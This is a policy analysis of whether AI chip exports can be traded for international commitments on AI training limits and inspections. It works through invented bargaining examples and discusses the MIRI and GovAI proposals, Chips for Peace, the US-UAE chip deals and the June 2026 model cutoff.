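Suppose a country holds 1,000 chips and can never buy another. If software keeps improving about threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, those chips will do nine times as much work at today's quality in two years. Meanwhile, the world's computing capacity will grow almost twelvefold if it keeps its recent pace of 3.4 times a year, so the country's share of it will fall by more than 90 percent. The smaller share matters a great deal to a military cyber command but very little to a tax office, at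 least until the office's chips begin to fail.

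## Whether computing capacity can be traded for commitments

The United States could also use its control over chips to bargain for inspections or limits on training in countries it is willing to supply. How much it can ask for depends on what each country would lose by refusing.

### How much a state will concede

The invented examples so far all follow one rule:

largest burden a state will accept = value of its AI use with the deal − value of its AI use without the deal

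To see what a free model changes, suppose the value of a state's AI use is the quality of its model times the square root of its chips, counted in thousands. Four times as many chips then give only twice the value, because a state gives its most important work to the first chips it gets. The chip-holding state offers 50,000 chips and its own closed model, which has a quality of 10. The best free model has a quality of 4 at first, but later someone publishes one with a quality of 10.

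| | State with 1,000 chips | State with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the deal | 71 | 122 |
| Value without it, weak free model | 4 | 40 |
| Largest burden, weak free model | 67 | 82 |
| Value without it, strong free model | 10 | 100 |
| Largest burden, strong free model | 61 | 22 |

The strong free model makes little difference to the state with 1,000 chips because that state can't do much with any model. The state with 100,000 chips mainly needed the closed model, so it would now lose little by refusing the deal. India, with about 38,000 chips in its public pool, would fall in between, at 32.

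If the chip-holding state leaves out its closed model, a free model raises the burden instead. Chips alone are worth 25 to the state with few chips when the free model is weak, and 61 when it is strong.

These results depend heavily on the square-root assumption. If a state always had more jobs of equal value for its agents, 50,000 extra chips would be worth as much to the state with 100,000 as to the one with 1,000. The chip-holding state would then keep a lot of power over both of them.

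Other sources of chips matter more than free models. If the state with 1,000 chips could rent 20,000 from another supplier, its outside option would rise from 10 to 46 and the largest burden would fall from 61 to 25. The free model lowered that burden by only 6.

### What a state loses by breaking its promise

A state would accept these burdens before it receives anything. Once it has the goods, it may be tempted to keep them and expel the inspectors. If the goods were a model's weights, it would lose nothing by doing so, because nobody can delete its copy.

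Chips wear out, and newer ones overtake them, so the supplier can punish a broken promise by refusing to send more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. The paper's draft agreement restricts chips less than the machines for making them, on the grounds that chips typically last only a few years, while a country that obtained a chip factory and then left the agreement could supply itself for many years.

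Suppose the state with 1,000 chips accepts the deal, receives the 50,000 and immediately breaks its promise. The supplier sends no more chips, and a fifth of those delivered fail each year. The state can replace its original 1,000 from other suppliers, and it runs the strong free model throughout.

| Years since supply stopped | Chips left | Value of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51,000 | 71 |
| 1 | 41,000 | 64 |
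| 2 | 31,000 | 56 |
| 3 | 21,000 | 46 |
| 4 | 11,000 | 33 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 |

A state that breaks its promise has lost only 7 after a year. Over five years, its AI use is worth about 42 a year on average, 30 less than if it had kept its word. A government that looks five years ahead will therefore give up as much as 30 a year to keep its promise, while one that looks only to next year will give up no more than 7. Either would have agreed to give up 61 to get the chips, so a supplier that demands the full 61 and delivers everything at once should expect the other side to cheat.

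A state that gets its AI as tokens from a foreign host loses all 61 on the day the host cuts it off. Withholding chips takes effect much more slowly, but threatening to do so is stronger than any threat a state can make after giving away weights.

Chips that their maker could switch off remotely would change this. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the tools that inspectors might use, and think such mechanisms need two to five more years of development before they could resist a skilled government. A buyer would probably pay less for chips that a foreign government could turn off.

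### Four things a chip-holding state can offer

A chip-holding state could reserve chips for another country in a data center abroad, pay for that country's tokens, or help it with electricity and engineers, all without handing over any chips. The costs in this table use the American prices and running costs given earlier, and assume that a gas plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt.

| Offer | Cost to the giver | How easily the giver can withdraw it | Risk of misuse |
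|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to buy 50,000 chips | Almost nothing, since the buyer pays about $2.3 billion | It can refuse replacements, but installed chips keep working | High, because the buyer can train models or pass the chips on |
| 50,000 chips reserved abroad | About $1 billion a year | The same day | Medium, because the landlord can restrict how tenants use the chips |
| Tokens for ten long exchanges a day for 10 million people | About $200 million a year | The same day | Low, because the host sees requests and can refuse them |
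| A 100-megawatt power plant and 40 engineers | About $200 million once, plus $4 million a year | The engineers can leave, but the plant stays | Low, though the plant will power anyone's chips |

Permission to buy chips is the only offer that brings in money, which helps explain why governments prefer it. A less obvious drawback is that during a shortage, a chip sold abroad is one an American company can't have.

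A chip owner can limit the chips it reserves for a customer to running models. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running one. Slow cables between the machines would therefore let the customer run Kimi K3 but make it very hard to train a successor. The customer could still choose its own model and keep some privacy, which it can't do when it buys tokens.

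Help with electricity is harder to use as a threat later than chips or engineers, but a country like Kenya might concede more for it than for chips.

### Proposals for a bargain

Researchers were proposing to trade computing capacity for commitments before free models came close to the best closed ones. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveys what leading AI states could share: the resources for building AI (such as chips, data and skilled people), access to finished systems, and a share of the profits.

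The argument for a bargain is that every state gains if all of them follow safety rules, but each may be tempted to ignore the rules while the others comply. Limiting access to AI's benefits to members of an agreement would give states a reason to join. Sharing those benefits might also slow a race, because a government that expects part of the gains has less reason to gamble on a risky project of its own. But sharing could instead speed the race up by bringing a lagging state close enough to the leader to think it could win.

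GovAI's researchers warn that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. This has since become more true of models, which anyone can download, than of chips. They also worry that a giver could coerce a country, for example by requiring it to use only the giver's cloud services or to give up developing a competing model. They note that people who want poorer countries to control their own technology see this as a danger, while people who care about the giver's foreign policy may see it as an advantage.

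*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an arrangement closer to a treaty. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace," President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep dangerous AI from outsiders. The benefits might include subsidized access to advanced models, computing capacity for running models, or cash, and recipients would help choose among them. International experts and fellow members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules would risk losing access to advanced AI hardware and software.

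When O'Keefe published the plan in July 2024, losing software was a serious threat. An expelled member today could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most of the threat is now the loss of hardware. The plan already relied mainly on hardware. O'Keefe compared controlling chips to controlling highly enriched uranium, but conceded that chips have far more harmless uses. Those uses make a cutoff more painful but also harder to justify, because it would affect hospitals and schools as well as weapons laboratories.

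O'Keefe also warned that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement "but still walk away with shared assets," such as computing power and model weights.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, countries would accept limits on AI training and inspections of their chips in exchange for access to the chip trade. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Members would keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s at declared sites open to inspectors, where they could still run existing models. They could normally buy chips from one another, but the coalition would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. If that didn't put enough pressure on outsiders, members could also stop them from renting chips or using hosted models.

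Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already published. Their draft agreement would forbid only large amounts of further training on such models. Small users could run the best of them without inspections, up to a limit of almost exactly 16 H200s, which is about a fiftieth of the limit in the November 2026 export rule. One user got Kimi K3 running on that many chips in the first days after its release. A single server with eight B300s, equal to about 27 H100s, would need inspections. A ministry could keep a small K3 service outside the agreement, but a country couldn't run a national one that way.

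Offering chips probably can't persuade the states that matter most to join. In the invented example, a state with 100,000 chips would accept a burden of only 22 in exchange for 50,000 more, and China has far more than 100,000 and can make its own. Scher and colleagues don't rely on chips to persuade powerful countries. They expect these countries to join only if doing so serves their security and economic interests, and hope a better understanding of the danger will change how they judge those interests. They concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

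Some advocates of strategic benefit sharing draw a related distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power. Money or monitored access to a model barely changes the balance of power between two states, and may be enough to win over a small country. To persuade a rival to stop its most advanced AI projects, the United States might have to share something that makes the rival stronger, such as unmonitored access to the best American models or a say in how the United States uses them.

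### The American chip deals with the United Arab Emirates

The closest real case is the sale of American chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI, and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the full campus could run about 2.5 million chips. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is developing a 1-gigawatt part of the campus, called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies.

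Six months later, the US Commerce Department approved the first large sales, authorizing up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and for Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Even if G42 alone bought 35,000, the chips would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the 200 megawatts planned for the campus's first stage.

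The approval depended on strict security assurances, including special safeguards for handling the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). The Emirati and American governments jointly oversee these safeguards. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, on top of the $1 trillion it has already invested.

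In July 2026 BIS went further and dropped the license requirement for some buyers. The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sets different terms for different buyers:

| Buyer in the UAE | Terms since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed |
| State-owned companies | Not covered by the agencies' approval |
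| G42 and Core42 | No license needed until April 6, 2027, by which time they must become US companies or apply for approval |
| Eight large American technology companies | No license needed |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other Emirati companies | License needed unless BIS approves the company |

The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. BIS is supposed to decide on other applicants within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls that approval process "undefined" and says some private Emirati companies will probably benefit less in the near term than the headlines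 suggested.

There seems to be no public count of the chips that have arrived. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported that the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on May 8, 2026 that the first batch had been delivered and more were coming, but he apparently gave no number. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were expected to start operating in 2026. That stage could power about 100,000 chips, so the campus probably had tens of thousands at most by then, a small share of the 2.5 million it could hold when complete.

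The deals show that a government will accept conditions to get chips, but not that it will limit its own AI, because none of the published conditions seems to cap the models the UAE may train. The United States may never have asked for limits on AI. It asked for chip security and investment, and in its July rule it also cited the UAE's help against Iran.

The United States had a tool for seeking commitments more widely until it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists leverage for deals between countries as one of the rule's three purposes.

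The American government has kept some control by granting access in steps. It approved a limited number of chips, let the first ones arrive, and then gave G42 license-free access until April 2027. If G42 broke its security promises, BIS could refuse to renew that access before most of the campus had its chips. The supplier in the invented example lacked this protection because it delivered everything at once.

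The campus may also give other countries a new seller of AI services. Al Otaiba said it would be able to serve about half the world's population, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sees AI services as a possible export. Kenya's government, for example, could then buy tokens from Abu Dhabi as well as from American hosts. Washington would still have some control over this supply, because the license-free chips can go only to users that BIS has approved.

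Emirati buyers are also trying to depend less on foreign hosts. The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) describes a March agreement between Nvidia and Aleria, an Emirati company that builds AI systems under local control. Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, said only about 30 percent of its work needs such systems, but that this part is the most critical.

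### Whether threats drive buyers to China

A buyer that fears a cutoff may turn to China before one happens. China has been making offers since at least July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organization and promised to share technology, according to NIPP, an American national security think tank.

China can weaken American bargaining power with a much smaller offer than the American one. If China offers the state that has 1,000 chips the equivalent of 5,000 GB300s, the state's outside option rises from 10 to 24, and the largest burden it will accept from the United States falls from 61 to 47. An offer a tenth the size of the American one thus removes nearly a quarter of American bargaining power, because each additional chip is worth less to the state than the one before. At four Huawei chips to one GB300, the offer would take 20,000 Huawei chips, which China could supply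 to one friendly country but not to dozens.

The UAE shows no sign of leaving so far. "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," Ambassador Al Otaiba said in Washington when he announced a chip delivery. An ambassador would be expected to say this on such an occasion, but the Emirati orders for Nvidia chips support the claim.

Inconsistent rules may push partners away more than threats do. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains with eleven other signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). Washington asks partners to coordinate their export controls with its own, but it allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security told the think tank CEPA that this "reads as selective accommodation." A government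 that gives up Chinese customers at Washington's request will not want Nvidia selling to them.

### Companies that would rather sell

When a government blocks chip sales, its own companies lose money. On the day of the November 2025 approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. At about $46,000 each, they would cost roughly $28 billion, and the approval covered at most 6 percent of them. Nvidia therefore has a strong reason to lobby against conditions that would make Saudi Arabia abandon the deal.

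Companies have less reason to resist when the government pays them. If the United States reserved 50,000 data center chips or bought tokens for Kenya, a cloud company would get a customer with good credit. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and Congress would have to approve about $1 billion a year for the chips or about $200 million a year for the tokens.

Politicians may also use chip sales for other purposes. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the export rule, which favored MGX, and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Whether or not the investment influenced the rule, other governments may conclude that money will get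 them further than accepting inspections.

When Jensen Huang briefly lost his job at Nvidia in November 2026, members of Congress used the scandal to promote several bills to tighten chip controls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its contracts in the Gulf, pay more attention to compliance and make "fewer splashy announcements." Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the Gulf deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments.

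### What the June 2026 order did to American promises

The strongest reason to doubt an American promise of access is the June 2026 order that cut off foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found screening every user too complex and took both models offline for everyone, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Soon afterward, OpenAI agreed to let the US government approve each customer for its new GPT-5.6 model.

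The foreign customers hadn't broken any promise. Haitham Mengad, cofounder of a music company that had come to rely on Fable, told Dawn that losing it made him realize "it's almost like a drug." Oren Michels, chief executive of the software company Barndoor AI, said that companies used to buy from a single AI developer but now "no one buys only one."

The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June, so the June order can explain only the end of that decline. Dawn reported that closed models had also been getting more expensive to use.

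The order did not touch chips, and a month later the US loosened its policy on chips for the UAE. But chip promises haven't been stable either. The Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to NIPP. The withdrawal helped most buyers, but it showed how fast the terms can change.

A government offered tokens therefore has to allow for the chance that the supply will stop. Suppose the state with 1,000 chips thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a cutoff within a year. If it is offered tokens worth as much as 50,000 chips, a cutoff would return it to a value of 10, so the deal is worth 56 on average and the state will accept a burden of up to 46. If it is offered the 50,000 chips themselves, a cutoff would still leave it with a value of 64 after a year, and it will accept a burden of up to 60. The GovAI researchers add that a country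 that had planned around a benefit and then lost it could end up worse off than if nobody had promised it.

A mixed offer could reduce the doubts on both sides. The United States might deliver 5,000 chips for the state's most sensitive work and supply the rest as tokens.

| Offer | Largest burden the state will accept | Largest burden it will keep bearing once the deal starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | 60 | 30, if it looks five years ahead |
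| Tokens only | 46 | 61 |
| 5,000 chips, and tokens for the rest | 50 | 47 |

The smaller number in each row is roughly the burden both sides can rely on. It is 30 for chips, limited by the recipient's temptation to cheat, and 46 for tokens, limited by the recipient's distrust of the supplier. The mixed offer supports a slightly larger burden than either and lets the recipient keep its confidential files at home.

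Tokens can secure larger commitments than chips only if the recipient has some trust in the supplier. If an order like the one in June persuaded the state that the chance of a cutoff was one in two, it would accept a burden of only 31 in exchange for tokens from the United States, a third less than before.
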